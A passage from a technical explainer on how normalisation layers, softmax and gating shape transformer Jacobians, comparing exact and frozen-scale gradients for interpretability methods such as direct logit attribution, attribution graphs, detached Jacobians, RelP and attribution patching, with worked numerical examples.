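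D is the diagonal matrix with the gain γ on its diagonal. It multiplies each output coordinate by its own factor after the projection, so Jx is still zero when ε is zero. But J is no longer symmetric, and the output changes need not be perpendicular to x. The LayerNorm bias is constant, so it does not affect the derivative.

The gain can partly offset the division by the normalisation scale. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, prove that LayerNorm's Jacobian multiplies a vector's length by at most the largest absolute gain divided by the standard deviation. The bound holds because projections never lengthen a vector.

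When ε is above zero, multiplying out the formula gives Jx = (ε/r²)y, where y is the output. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the radial derivative Jx is a hundred-thousandth of the output when the root mean square of x is 1, and 9 per cent of it when the root mean square is 0.01. The Jacobian therefore removes the radial component almost exactly for ordinary hidden states, but only approximately for very small ones.

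Small vectors cause more trouble because the factor 1/r becomes large. Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, encountered this problem in a fine-tuning method that applies normalisation Jacobians directly. OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 have a normalisation layer on the MLP's output, and the root mean square of that output varies widely between unusual tokens. The Jacobian could amplify the signal sharply, so they set a minimum of 0.5 for the root mean square in the formula, which leaves typical tokens unaffected.

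### How the error grows with the step

To see when the linear prediction fails, divide δ by the length of x and split the result into a radial part a x̂ and a perpendicular part w. For RMSNorm without gain or ε, the exact output is

√d · ((1 + a) x̂ + w) / √((1 + a)² + ‖w‖²)

Expanding this to second order gives

√d · (x̂ + w − a w − ½‖w‖² x̂)

Here √d x̂ is the original output and √d w is Jδ, so the last two terms are the leading part of the error in the linear prediction. The term −a w appears because a longer vector turns less when we add the same sideways change. The term −½‖w‖² x̂ brings the output back onto the sphere, which the linear prediction leaves by moving in a straight line.

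Both a and ‖w‖ are proportional to ‖δ‖/‖x‖, so for small steps in a fixed direction the error grows as the square of this ratio. The exact formula depends on δ only through δ/‖x‖, so multiplying both x and δ by ten leaves the error unchanged.

For δ = (0, 4) the ratio is 0.8, and the error has length 0.287, about 20 per cent of the output's length. For δ = (0, 0.4) the ratio is 0.08, and the error has length 0.0044, or 0.3 per cent. The second-order terms predict an error of (0.0025, −0.0039) for the smaller step, close to the true (0.0025, −0.0036). For the larger step they predict (0.250, −0.391), but the true error is (0.191, −0.214), so higher-order terms also matter at that size.

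### One residual step, and several

In a pre-norm model, each residual step has the form h′ = h + F(Norm(h)), where F is an attention component or an MLP. If ε is zero, lengthening h by 10 per cent leaves Norm(h) unchanged, so F adds the same vector as before and h′ changes by exactly 0.1h. So when the exact Jacobian of the step, I + J_F J_Norm, is applied to h, the second term contributes nothing and the result is h.

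For attention, this holds when the hidden states at all other positions are fixed. The effect on later positions is also zero, because they depend on this position only through keys and values computed from Norm(h).

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. So h is an eigenvector of the step's Jacobian with eigenvalue 1. Jaca and colleagues also describe the identity path as carrying forward the radial part of a change, which the projection removes from the component's input.

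The result covers a whole block only if attention and the MLP take the same normalised state as input. In the standard block, the MLP comes after attention. If attention adds f to h, lengthening h by 10 per cent changes the MLP's input from Norm(h + f) to Norm(1.1h + f), and these point in different directions unless f is parallel to h. The Jacobian of the second normalisation layer maps h + f to zero, so J_Norm h = −J_Norm f. To first order, lengthening h by 1 per cent therefore has the same effect on the MLP's input as shortening f by 1 per cent.

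For example, let h = (3, 4) and f = (0, 4). Increasing h by 10 per cent changes the MLP's normalised input from (0.497, 1.324) to (0.517, 1.316). This small change alters what the MLP adds, which in turn alters the input of the next attention component. Over several blocks, the exact Jacobian applied to h gives h plus all of these corrections.

The size of the corrections depends on how much of the later residual stream comes from h. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) points out that normalised inputs lie in a bounded set, so each component's contribution has a maximum length, however long the hidden state is. If h is much longer than everything added after it, later additions hardly change its direction, and the single-step result is a good approximation. The approximation is poor for an early hidden state that later contributions outweigh.

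### Growth of the residual stream

The factor 1/r gets smaller as hidden states get longer. Everett calculates this growth for pre-norm networks of feedforward blocks with random weights. Each block adds a vector of roughly constant length, nearly perpendicular to the current state, so by Pythagoras the squared lengths add. With a ReLU activation and standard settings, the mean square after ℓ blocks is about 1 + ℓ/2. This predicts a root mean square of 13.9 after 384 blocks, and the measured value was about 14.5. The derivative through each block's component therefore falls in proportion to 1/√ℓ, relative to the identity term.

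Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, reaches a similar conclusion for untrained transformers with attention. The variance of the hidden states grows linearly with depth, and the squared derivative of LayerNorm falls as one over the variance, so the overall Jacobian grows as a power of depth rather than exponentially. For example, if block b multiplies the squared size of the Jacobian by 1 + 1/b, the total factor after 100 blocks is 101, whereas doubling at every block would give about 10³⁰. On real images, the theory's predictions for the middle and deep blocks of a 128-block vision transformer were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values.

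These calculations describe untrained networks. When Everett checked GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on a fixed prompt, hidden states grew faster in the trained models than in the untrained ones, mostly in the final blocks. The MLP derivatives still shrank relative to the identity term. The √ℓ rule is a baseline, and anyone analysing a trained model should measure the lengths of the hidden states directly.

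On their own, the MLP and attention tend to amplify small changes. Jaca and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each component's own Jacobian lengthened a change at every layer in the direction it stretches most. The normalisation layer before each component counteracts this amplification when the hidden state has a large norm.

The scale also varies between tokens at the same layer. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates of size 0.5, and one of them becomes a massive activation of 500. The root mean square rises from 0.5 to 7.8, so the factor 1/r falls about sixteenfold for every component that reads this position. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* argues that this matters in training because, when a token receives unusually large gradients, a longer hidden state can shrink the gradients passed to earlier layers.

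A smaller derivative in a later layer therefore does not show that the layer matters less. A fair comparison uses steps that are the same fraction of the hidden state's norm at each layer.

### Other placements

In a post-norm model, the normalisation Jacobian also multiplies the identity term, so it deletes the direction of the sum h + F(h). A small change to the sum in this direction does not affect anything later at that position. The single-step result does not carry over, because F takes h without normalising it first, so lengthening h can change what F adds.

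*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) explains that when the sum grows longer, the rescaling in post-norm shrinks the whole gradient, while in pre-norm it shrinks only the part that passes through the component. The bound of Trochelmann and colleagues implies that LayerNorm shrinks every gradient once the standard deviation exceeds the largest gain. Their training method for post-norm models penalises variances above 1 and scales down what each component adds. Post-norm is still relevant because this method reached a perplexity of 19.1 (lower is better), against 19.8 for the best pre-norm variant they tested and 24.8 for plain post-norm.

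Some models also normalise queries and keys inside each attention head, which leaves the residual stream itself unchanged. For a query q with d_k coordinates, the Jacobian is (√d_k/‖q‖)(I − q̂q̂ᵀ), the same formula in a smaller space. Doubling a query normally doubles all its scores and concentrates the attention weights on the highest ones, but it has no effect once queries are normalised. A change in the hidden state that only lengthens the query therefore has zero derivative through the attention weights, although it may still affect the value vectors.

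| Placement | Jacobian of one residual step | Small changes that the projection deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | I + J_F J_Norm | Along h, in the component's input |
| Post-norm | J_Norm (I + J_F) | Along h + F(h), in everything later at that position |
| Peri-norm (input and output of the component) | I + J_Norm2 J_F J_Norm1 | Along h in the component's input, and along the component's output in what it adds |
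| Queries and keys | As for the model's main placement, with extra factors inside J_F | Along a query or key, in the attention weights |

### Separating the rescaling from the projection

A known problem with deep post-norm networks is that the Jacobian from input to output responds appreciably to only a few directions. Every normalisation layer deletes a direction, so the projection seemed a plausible cause. Everett tested this on untrained feedforward networks with 256 coordinates and up to 384 blocks by measuring the Jacobian's effective rank. The effective rank equals the number of coordinates if a matrix stretches all directions equally and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates.

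The control was RMSNorm with its normalisation scale frozen (a detached rescaling), as in Circuit Tracer. Freezing the scale leaves all outputs the same but changes the Jacobian to (√d/‖x‖) I, which has no projection.

The effective rank collapsed just as it did with ordinary post-norm, and the two ranks differed by at most 0.4 per cent of the full rank across all settings. A network with no normalisation collapsed at the same rate. In the reverse test, products of up to 384 random projections without rescaling kept at least 98 per cent of the full rank.

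The explanation is the size of the component's Jacobian relative to the identity term, since multiplying a whole Jacobian by a number doesn't change its effective rank. Post-norm resets the length of the hidden state after every block, so the component's share of the Jacobian doesn't shrink with depth, and every block keeps reducing the rank. In a pre-norm network the share falls and the rank levels off. The collapse also hurt performance, leaving post-norm networks whose effective rank had fallen to 1 or 2 per cent of the width close to chance on CIFAR-10 images after training.

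This is strong evidence about the number of surviving directions in untrained feedforward networks, but it doesn't show that an analyst can ignore the projection. The largest difference was 0.0039 of the full rank, or one direction in 256. Losing one direction hardly affects a count, but for gradient times input the lost direction is the hidden state itself, so losing it reduces the total to zero.

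### Jacobians of trained models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the full Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples. They also analysed OLMo before training, which helps separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues were complex. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix rotates vectors as well as stretching them. The paper treats this as evidence that trained transformers pass information through rotations, but the percentage alone is weak evidence of what a model has learned. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with independent normal entries has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99 per cent of its eigenvalues are complex too.

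The researchers took the 64 input directions that each block stretches most and measured their overlap with the output directions the block sends them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. When the researchers subtracted the identity term, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, so the late blocks look symmetric mainly because the identity term makes up more of their Jacobian. Growth of the residual stream would produce this effect, but the measurement doesn't rule out a contribution from the learned weights.

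Patil and colleagues roughly checked how close the late blocks are to the identity by computing gradients for MLP weights as if every later block were the identity, using only the unembedding and the normalisation layers. In the last quarter of the layers of six models, the cosine similarity between these gradients and the true ones averaged between 0.47 and 0.59. The identity path accounts for much of the gradient there, but not all of it.

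Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of successive blocks. In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for all 32 together. In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product was about 326 before training and 42 after it. These figures are not comparable with Everett's, because Fernando and Guitchounts weight directions by squared stretch and Everett does not.

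The paper concludes that the narrowing is learned and not architectural, but some of it was present before training. In the untrained OLMo, the last block alone had an effective rank of about 4,006, and stacking the blocks reduced this to 326. Training reduced it by a further factor of eight. The first block may be partly responsible for the reduction in the untrained model. In GPT-2, Everett left the first block out of some measurements because its input was short, so the factor 1/r made its Jacobian unusually large.

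Eigenvalues alone would not have revealed the narrowing. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) sends (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), a vector about ten times as long, even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5. A matrix like this one, without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, is called non-normal. When the researchers removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian in Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, similarly found that in small models that apply one block repeatedly, a disturbance could grow in one iteration even when all the eigenvalues were smaller than 1 in size.

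Effective rank weights directions by their response to very small changes. Directions with a weaker response still reach the output, and a large change along one of them can have a large effect. Fernando and Guitchounts describe effective rank as an upper bound on the number of independent features a forward pass can propagate, but this doesn't follow, and a low value doesn't mean that Llama can carry only seven features from input to output.

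The Jacobians are also narrower in scope than the word "exact" suggests. The researchers passed each hidden state through an isolated copy of the block with no other tokens in the context, so the attention weight is always 1 and every derivative through the attention weights is zero. The eigenvalues come from a Jacobian averaged over all 1,000 samples. In any one sample, the hidden state is an eigenvector of a residual step's Jacobian, with eigenvalue 1. The average generally has no such eigenvector, because it mixes projections that each delete a different direction.

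## Choosing whether to differentiate normalisation or hold it fixed

Computing a gradient through a transformer requires choosing whether to differentiate the normalisation scale, which gives the exact Jacobian, or hold it fixed, which gives a frozen one. In PyTorch the difference is one call to `detach()`, which stops the gradient at that point. The call doesn't change the model's outputs, so they can't be used to tell which Jacobian a program has computed. A simple test is to sum gradient times input over the final hidden state. The exact Jacobian gives nearly zero, and the frozen one gives the logit, apart from any bias terms.

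### Conservation and its failure in LayerNorm

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified LayerNorm and attention heads as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. They judged explanations by conservation, the requirement that the scores of all the inputs add up to the output. Their framework is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output score, called relevance, backwards through the network. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs. Gradient times input fits this description, so one can check whether each layer loses any relevance.

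For LayerNorm without its gain and bias, they proved that

total relevance of inputs = (1 − Var(x)/(ε + Var(x))) × total relevance of outputs

The factor in brackets simplifies to ε/(ε + Var(x)). We can check it against the radial derivative from the previous section. If g is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the layer's output y, the total relevance is g · y after the layer and g · Jx before it, and Jx is exactly this factor times y. The factor is almost zero for ordinary hidden states, so nearly all the relevance disappears. (The paper describes the average as running over tokens, whereas LayerNorm in a language model averages over the coordinates of one token. The algebra is the same.)

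Even when the total is near zero, the individual scores could be large, cancel each other out, and still rank the inputs sensibly. Ali and colleagues tested whether they do after proposing a fix.

The fix is to treat the normalisation scale and the attention weights as constants. Holding the scale constant makes LayerNorm a linear map. Gradient times input on the modified network then conserves relevance, except for the share attributed to bias terms. It also takes less time, 0.012 seconds per example against 0.017 for the unmodified gradient, because there is less to differentiate.

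The main test began with a sentence containing only placeholder tokens and restored the original words one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. A good ranking should raise the probability of the correct class quickly, so the researchers measured the area under the curve of that probability. They used nine datasets: seven of text, one of images and one of molecules. The table gives the results for two sets of film reviews and one of tweets.

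| Held fixed in the gradient | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews | Tweet emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Normalisation scales | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

A random order scored 0.664, 0.673 and 0.516. Freezing the normalisation scales improved the result on all nine datasets, while freezing only the attention weights improved it on six. In a second test, the researchers removed the words with the lowest scores first and measured how much the output changed. On SST-2, the squared error fell from 2.10 to 1.78 with the scales frozen, and to 1.56 with both the scales and the attention weights frozen.

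These results support freezing the scale, and the separate variants show that most of the gain came from normalisation. But the models were classifiers, and a sentence of placeholders is an unusual input.

### Both Jacobians on one example

The vector x = (3, 4) from the earlier example has an RMSNorm output of (0.849, 1.131). Suppose one component added (3, 0) to the residual stream and another added (0, 4). The exact Jacobian turns these parts into (0.543, −0.407) and (−0.543, 0.407), which sum to zero. The frozen Jacobian multiplies both parts by 1/r = 0.283, giving (0.849, 0) and (0, 1.131), which sum to the output.

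A short formula connects the two results. For a part p of the hidden state,

exact share = frozen share − (p · x/‖x‖²) × output

The fraction p · x/‖x‖² measures how much of the hidden state's length the part supplies. It is 0.36 for (3, 0) and 0.64 for (0, 4), and the fractions for all parts sum to one. For the second output coordinate, the part (0, 4) has a frozen share of 1.131 and an exact share of 1.131 − 0.64 × 1.131 = 0.407. When the output is positive, a part's exact share is therefore positive only if the part supplies a larger fraction of the output than of the length. A component that wrote the entire hidden state would have an exact share of zero, whatever the output. This may be why freezing the scale improved the word rankings so much.

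The frozen Jacobian does worse when it has to predict the effect of a small change.

| Change to (3, 4) | True output | Exact Jacobian | Frozen Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (0, 0.4) | (0.797, 1.168) | (0.794, 1.172) | (0.849, 1.245) |
| Add (0, 4) | (0.497, 1.324) | (0.305, 1.539) | (0.849, 2.263) |
| Remove (0, 4) | (1.414, 0) | (1.392, 0.724) | (0.849, 0) |
| Add (1, −1) | (1.131, 0.849) | (1.165, 0.894) | (1.131, 0.849) |

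When we add (0, 4), the frozen Jacobian's prediction is off by 1.00 and the exact Jacobian's by 0.29. Making the step ten times smaller reduces the exact Jacobian's error by a factor of 65 but the frozen Jacobian's by only 11. The frozen Jacobian is wrong to first order, so its error never becomes small relative to the change, however small the step. This is why the usual rule is to freeze the scale when splitting an output into contributions and to differentiate it when predicting a small change.

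The last two rows of the table show that the rule doesn't extend to large changes. Removing (0, 4) gives the frozen Jacobian a smaller error (0.57) than the exact one (0.72). Adding (1, −1) turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), which has the same length, so the normalisation scale stays constant and the frozen prediction has no error, while the exact Jacobian overshoots slightly.

The two predictions differ only in the radial part of a change, meaning the part along the hidden state, which the frozen Jacobian keeps and the exact one drops. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.016 with the hidden state, so the choice hardly matters for random perturbations of a single normalisation layer. It does matter for component outputs, because they add up to the hidden state and so at least some of them must point partly along it.

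### Dividing up a logit

Direct logit attribution is the simplest method that relies on a frozen scale. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the vectors that add up to the final hidden state of a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, the logit of a token with unembedding vector u is

logit = Σₖ u · (γ ⊙ cₖ)/r

With r fixed, each term is one component's contribution. If u is (1, 2) and the gain is one, the hidden state (3, 4) produces a logit of 3.11, of which the first component contributes 0.85 and the second 2.26. For LayerNorm, the analyst also subtracts the mean from each cₖ separately, which is allowed because centring is linear, and counts the bias β as a separate contribution. Analysts often divide up a difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome", because raising all logits equally does not change the probabilities.

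All the terms have the same r, so r affects their sizes but not the ranking of components within one prompt. A component that writes the same vector in two prompts therefore gets a smaller share in the prompt whose hidden state has the larger norm.

A component's contribution doesn't predict how much the logit will change if the component is deleted. In the example, the second component contributes 2.26, but removing it lowers the logit by only 1.70, to 1.41, because the normalisation scale falls from 3.54 to 2.12 and amplifies the first component's output. In a real model, removing an early component also changes what later components compute. Direct logit attribution ignores these indirect effects, so it may assign almost no contribution to an MLP that retrieves a fact for a later attention head to copy.

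Anthropic's attribution graphs, from *Circuit Tracing* (2025) by Ameisen and colleagues, extend the same idea to steps inside the model. The method, introduced in the first section as Circuit Tracer, replaces each MLP with learned features that approximate it. An error term corrects the approximation so that the replacement gives the same output as the model on the chosen prompt. With the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed, the input to each feature is a linear function of earlier features. Each edge in the graph is one term of that function, the earlier feature's activation times a frozen derivative.

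Freezing normalisation matters here for the same reason as in the logit formula. With an exact derivative, each edge would lose an amount proportional to the source's share of the hidden state's length, and the edges would no longer add up to the feature's input. The edges describe only the computation on one prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graphs by suppressing or strengthening features and running the model again.

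### Freezing a whole network

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) applied freezing to every nonlinear operation between the input embeddings and the final output vector. The approach comes from image denoising. A network of linear layers without biases and ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, satisfies y = J(x)x with its ordinary Jacobian. A transformer doesn't, but Golden observed that each of its operations has the form A(x) · x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. Fixing A(x) at its value on the actual input x* and differentiating only the remaining x gives what he calls the detached Jacobian. The recipe has a rule for each kind of component:

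1. In a normalisation layer, fix the scale and differentiate the numerator.
2. In an activation function such as Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx), fix the sigmoid. In a SwiGLU layer, which multiplies Swish(Wx) by a second linear function Zx, fix the whole Swish factor and differentiate Zx.
3. In attention, fix the softmax weights and differentiate the values.

The effect on one residual step is easy to see. Applied to the hidden state h, the exact Jacobian of a pre-norm step returns h, whereas the frozen one returns h plus the component's full output, which is the next hidden state. Chaining the steps reproduces the final output vector as

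y* = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ*

where xᵢ* is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its detached Jacobian. In Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices has 3,072 rows and columns. Computing the full set for eight tokens took about 10 seconds.

The reconstruction had a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision, while the ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the output. Golden reported results for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and for versions of Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), an earlier version of the work, covered models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B and reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. At each precision, the error is what one would expect from rounding.

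The small error shows that the code is correct, but it isn't evidence about how the model works. If each operation equals A(x*) · x* and there are no biases, the formula must reproduce the output. GPT-2 has biases, so an analyst has to account for them separately for the total to match.

Golden then analysed the matrices using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix stretches each input direction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B corresponded to candidate next words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions corresponded to words in the prompt such as "bridge". In Qwen 3 14B, the directions for intermediate layers became readable at around layer 25.

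Golden also measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. He concludes that language models operate in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces".

### Many matrices for one output

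The main objection to this kind of analysis is that a frozen map is guaranteed to give the correct output for only one input, and many other matrices give the same output for that input. If Jx = y, then (J + M)x = y for any matrix M with Mx = 0. A 3,072 × 3,072 matrix has more than nine million entries, but reproducing one output vector from one input vector imposes only 3,072 conditions on them.

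Two matrices can reproduce the same RMSNorm output but attribute it differently to parts of the input. For the input x = (3, 4), the frozen Jacobian is 0.283 times the identity and gives the output y = (0.849, 1.131). The matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖², with rows (0.102, 0.136) and (0.136, 0.181), gives the same output. For the second output coordinate, the frozen Jacobian attributes all of the 1.131 to the part (0, 4), while the alternative attributes 0.407 to (3, 0) and 0.724 to (0, 4). Both attributions sum to 1.131, so conservation is not a basis for choosing between them.

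The two matrices also differ in rank, since the first stretches all directions equally and the second sends all but one to zero. A low rank in a detached Jacobian could therefore depend on which terms are frozen as well as on the model. The exact Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied together were also dominated by a few directions, so freezing is probably not the only cause of the low rank. Still, the reconstruction error doesn't support a claim about dimension.

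A reason to prefer Golden's recipe to an arbitrary matrix is that it follows the model's own operations, since a normalisation layer multiplies a vector by 1/r. This argument is strong for a single normalisation layer, where the numerator is clearly the vector and the denominator a number. It is weaker for a product of two functions of the input, because one could fix either factor.

Golden acknowledges that the map fails a short distance from the input. The earlier version had "locally linear" in its title, although Golden already noted in the text that the map did not hold in the surrounding neighbourhood. The published version uses the more accurate "pointwise linear". In a ReLU network without biases, the same matrix usually remains valid throughout a region around the input, whereas in a transformer it is valid only at the input itself. Golden argues that this matters less for language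 models because real inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points between them. This is a reasonable defence if the goal is to describe one prompt, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to edit a hidden state, since edited states need not correspond to any tokens.

Golden's positive argument comes from steering experiments. He computed a detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied the embeddings of a new prompt by it, and mixed the result into the hidden states for that prompt. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted about a trip to Arizona, placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B generated text about a fictional Broadway show with that name. He takes these results as validation that the matrix captures real semantic representations.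 In a forum comment, he adds that the operators steer effectively because they are exact.

Exactness can't explain the steering results, because the matrix is guaranteed to be exact only for "The Golden Gate" and steering applies it to a different prompt. The evidence is also thin, since the published results are a pilot with one example for each of three models and no comparison with another matrix that reproduces the same output. If the steering matrix is close to rank one, as many of the full-model matrices were, it turns almost any input into a multiple of one fixed direction. The method would then amount to adding an ordinary steering vector, which doesn't require a frozen Jacobian.

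Other Jacobians can steer models too, so successful steering doesn't show that the frozen map is the correct one. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand obtained steering vectors for Qwen3-14B from the input directions that a Jacobian between two layers stretches most. They needed roughly 15 forward passes per pair of layers and tested the vectors on seven evaluations of risky behaviour. *Power Steering*, a forum post on the same method, describes this Jacobian as the response to small perturbations, whereas Golden's matrix is not meant to predict such responses.

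### Freezing to predict an intervention

We can choose between matrices by intervening on the model, but not by reconstruction. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares two quick estimates with the real effects of activation patching. Ordinary attribution patching uses the exact gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces this gradient with a coefficient from LRP, which in practice is a gradient with certain quantities held fixed. Both estimates need the same number of passes through the model.

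The researchers held the normalisation scale fixed in every model, along with the nonlinear factor in each activation function. For the gated MLPs of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, they also halved the relevance, because a product of two functions of the same input would otherwise count that input twice. The paper lists a rule for fixing the attention weights, but they did not apply it, so RelP as tested is a partly frozen Jacobian.

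The task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to", where the answer is "John". In each of 100 prompt pairs, the second prompt swapped the roles of the two names. The researchers patched activations from the second prompt into the first and measured how this changed the difference between the two names' logits. They then correlated these true effects with each method's estimates. The table gives the correlations for four of the eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

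| Patched activations | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.391, 0.769 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.395, 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.471, 0.622 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, with the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small the only exception. This result would be surprising if freezing were suitable only for dividing up outputs, because activation patching measures the effect of a change.

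Part of the explanation is that a patch replaces a whole activation, so the exact gradient's advantage for tiny steps may not apply. The step from (3, 4) to (4, 3) suggests another reason. A frozen normalisation scale gives the correct answer when the length stays the same, and hidden states from the same position in nearly identical prompts probably have similar lengths. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite a compatible diagnosis by Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors and the originator of attribution patching. He attributed the method's poor performance in the residual stream mainly to large activations and LayerNorm's nonlinearity.

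However, the experiments do not isolate the effect of the normalisation rule, because RelP also changed the treatment of activation functions. Many of its largest gains were on MLP outputs, so either rule could be responsible. Rerunning the comparison with only the scale fixed would settle this, as testing separate variants did for Ali and colleagues.

The correlations also don't measure whether RelP gets the size of the effects right. A correlation stays the same if every estimate doubles, so RelP could rank the activations correctly and still overstate every effect. Its correlations were lowest, between 0.55 and 0.62, on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. At that level, an analyst should use RelP to choose which activations to patch, then measure their effects by patching them.

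A second experiment compared freezing normalisation with integrated gradients as ways to find the sparse features that Pythia-70M, a small model, uses to match verbs to their subjects. Integrated gradients averages exact gradients at several points between the two activations, which accounts for some of the curvature. With 10 points, it needed several times as much computation as freezing, and the two methods found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

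The table below matches each type of question with a choice of Jacobian.

| Question | Choice | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each component add to this logit? | Frozen scale (direct logit attribution) | Misses indirect effects and the change in scale after a deletion |
| Which features fed into which on this prompt? | Frozen scale and attention weights (attribution graphs) | Does not explain why the attention weights took their values |
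| Which tokens supplied this output? | Frozen throughout (detached Jacobian) | Other matrices give the same total with different shares |
| What does a very small change do? | Exact | Error grows with the square of the step |
| Which activations are worth patching? | Partly frozen (RelP) | Weaker in the largest model tested, and sizes unverified |
| What happens if a component is removed? | Neither: rerun the model without it | Removal can produce hidden states the model never normally has |

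## Handling attention, gated MLPs and expert routing

The normalisation scale is only one of the nonlinear steps in a transformer. The others are the softmax inside attention, the activation functions and gates inside MLPs and, in mixture-of-experts models, the router that selects which sub-networks process each token.

### The softmax derivative

An attention head turns its scores s₁, s₂, … into weights pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Σₖ exp(sₖ). Raising the score sⱼ increases the numerator of its own weight and the denominator of every weight. By the quotient rule, the derivative of pⱼ is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and the derivative of any other weight pᵢ is −pᵢpⱼ. As a matrix,

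J = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal. Each row sums to zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Jaca and colleagues cite a proof that softmax also shrinks every change in the scores to at most half its length.

The head's output o is the average of the value vectors vₖ with these weights, so the effect of one score on the output is

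∂o/∂sⱼ = pⱼ(vⱼ − o)

Raising a position's attention score pulls the output towards that position's value vector. The derivative of the output with respect to the score is close to zero if the position has little weight, but also if its value vector is already close to the output. The value vector is close to the output when the position has almost all the weight, or when other positions with large weights have similar values. In either of these last two cases, the output may depend heavily on the position even though the derivative is small.

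Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores 8 and 0. The first weight is 0.9997, so the softmax is saturated and the weight's derivative with respect to its own score is only 0.0003. If a patch lowers that score by 10, the true weight falls to 0.119, but the gradient estimate is 0.996, which understates the change by a factor of about 260. In the reverse direction, starting from scores of −2 and 0, the derivative is 0.105, and raising the first score by 10 gives an estimated weight of 1.17, although no weight can exceed 1. The error for the same two prompts can therefore depend heavily on which one the analyst starts from.

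*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, treats saturation as a weakness of every method that uses derivatives at a single point. Its remedy is integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path from a chosen starting point to the input. In the example, the average is 0.088 per unit of score, which gives the exact change. But an accurate average takes many backward passes, and the result depends on the starting point.

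Freezing the attention weights, as Ali and colleagues did, avoids saturation but gives the queries and keys no attribution, even if they determine which positions the head attends to.

### How attribution patching overlooks components

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for important components that attribution patching ranks too low. Overestimates do little harm because analysts usually patch the top candidates directly and discover the mistake, but an underestimated component may never get patched. Patching everything is rarely practical because a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

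They identified saturated attention as one cause and fix it by recomputing the softmax. For a patched query, the method calculates new attention weights from the new query and the original keys, then multiplies the change in weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. In the example above, the change in weight is then exactly −0.880, and only the computation after the attention weights is still approximated linearly. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

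The researchers tested the fix on Pythia-12B with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, replacing activations with those from a prompt about Beijing and China. Many of the components that attribution patching had ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement strongly changed the attention weights. Most of the improvement in ranking attention components came from the softmax fix.

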